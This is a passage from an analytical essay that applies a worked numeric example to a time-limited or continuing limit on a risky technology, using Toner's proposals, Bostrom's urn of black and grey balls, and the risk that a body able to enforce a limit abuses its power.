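These measures could strengthen or weaken the case for a limit. Auditors and whistleblowers could increase the chance of learning the truth during a limit, but they could also provide earlier warnings without one. If audits gave a timely warning half the time, an expiring limit would need *q* above 0.38 instead of 0.19. So readers who support all of Toner's measures could still disagree about whether to have a limit.

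Toner's essay also gives reason to question the loss of 100 used in the example. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, an invention that would destroy civilisation. Toner suspects that many of the dangerous balls are grey, meaning that the harm depends on how society handles them. If better preparation could halve the loss, the thresholds would rise to 0.38 and 0.84, the same as with warnings. The example also treats the technology as either safe or catastrophic, while Toner suggests that people may have some influence over which it is.

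The example leaves out her worry about concentrated power. It assumes that a limit does no harm beyond the lost benefits, but a body strong enough to enforce one worldwide could abuse its power. If the limit brought a 1% chance of a loss of 100, limiting would be worth 1 less on average. The thresholds would then be 0.39 under expiry by default and 0.68 under continuation by default. If that chance were slightly above 4%, the limit would not be worthwhile even if researchers were certain to learn the truth. An expiry date would reduce this danger only if the enforcers gave up their powers when the limit ended.
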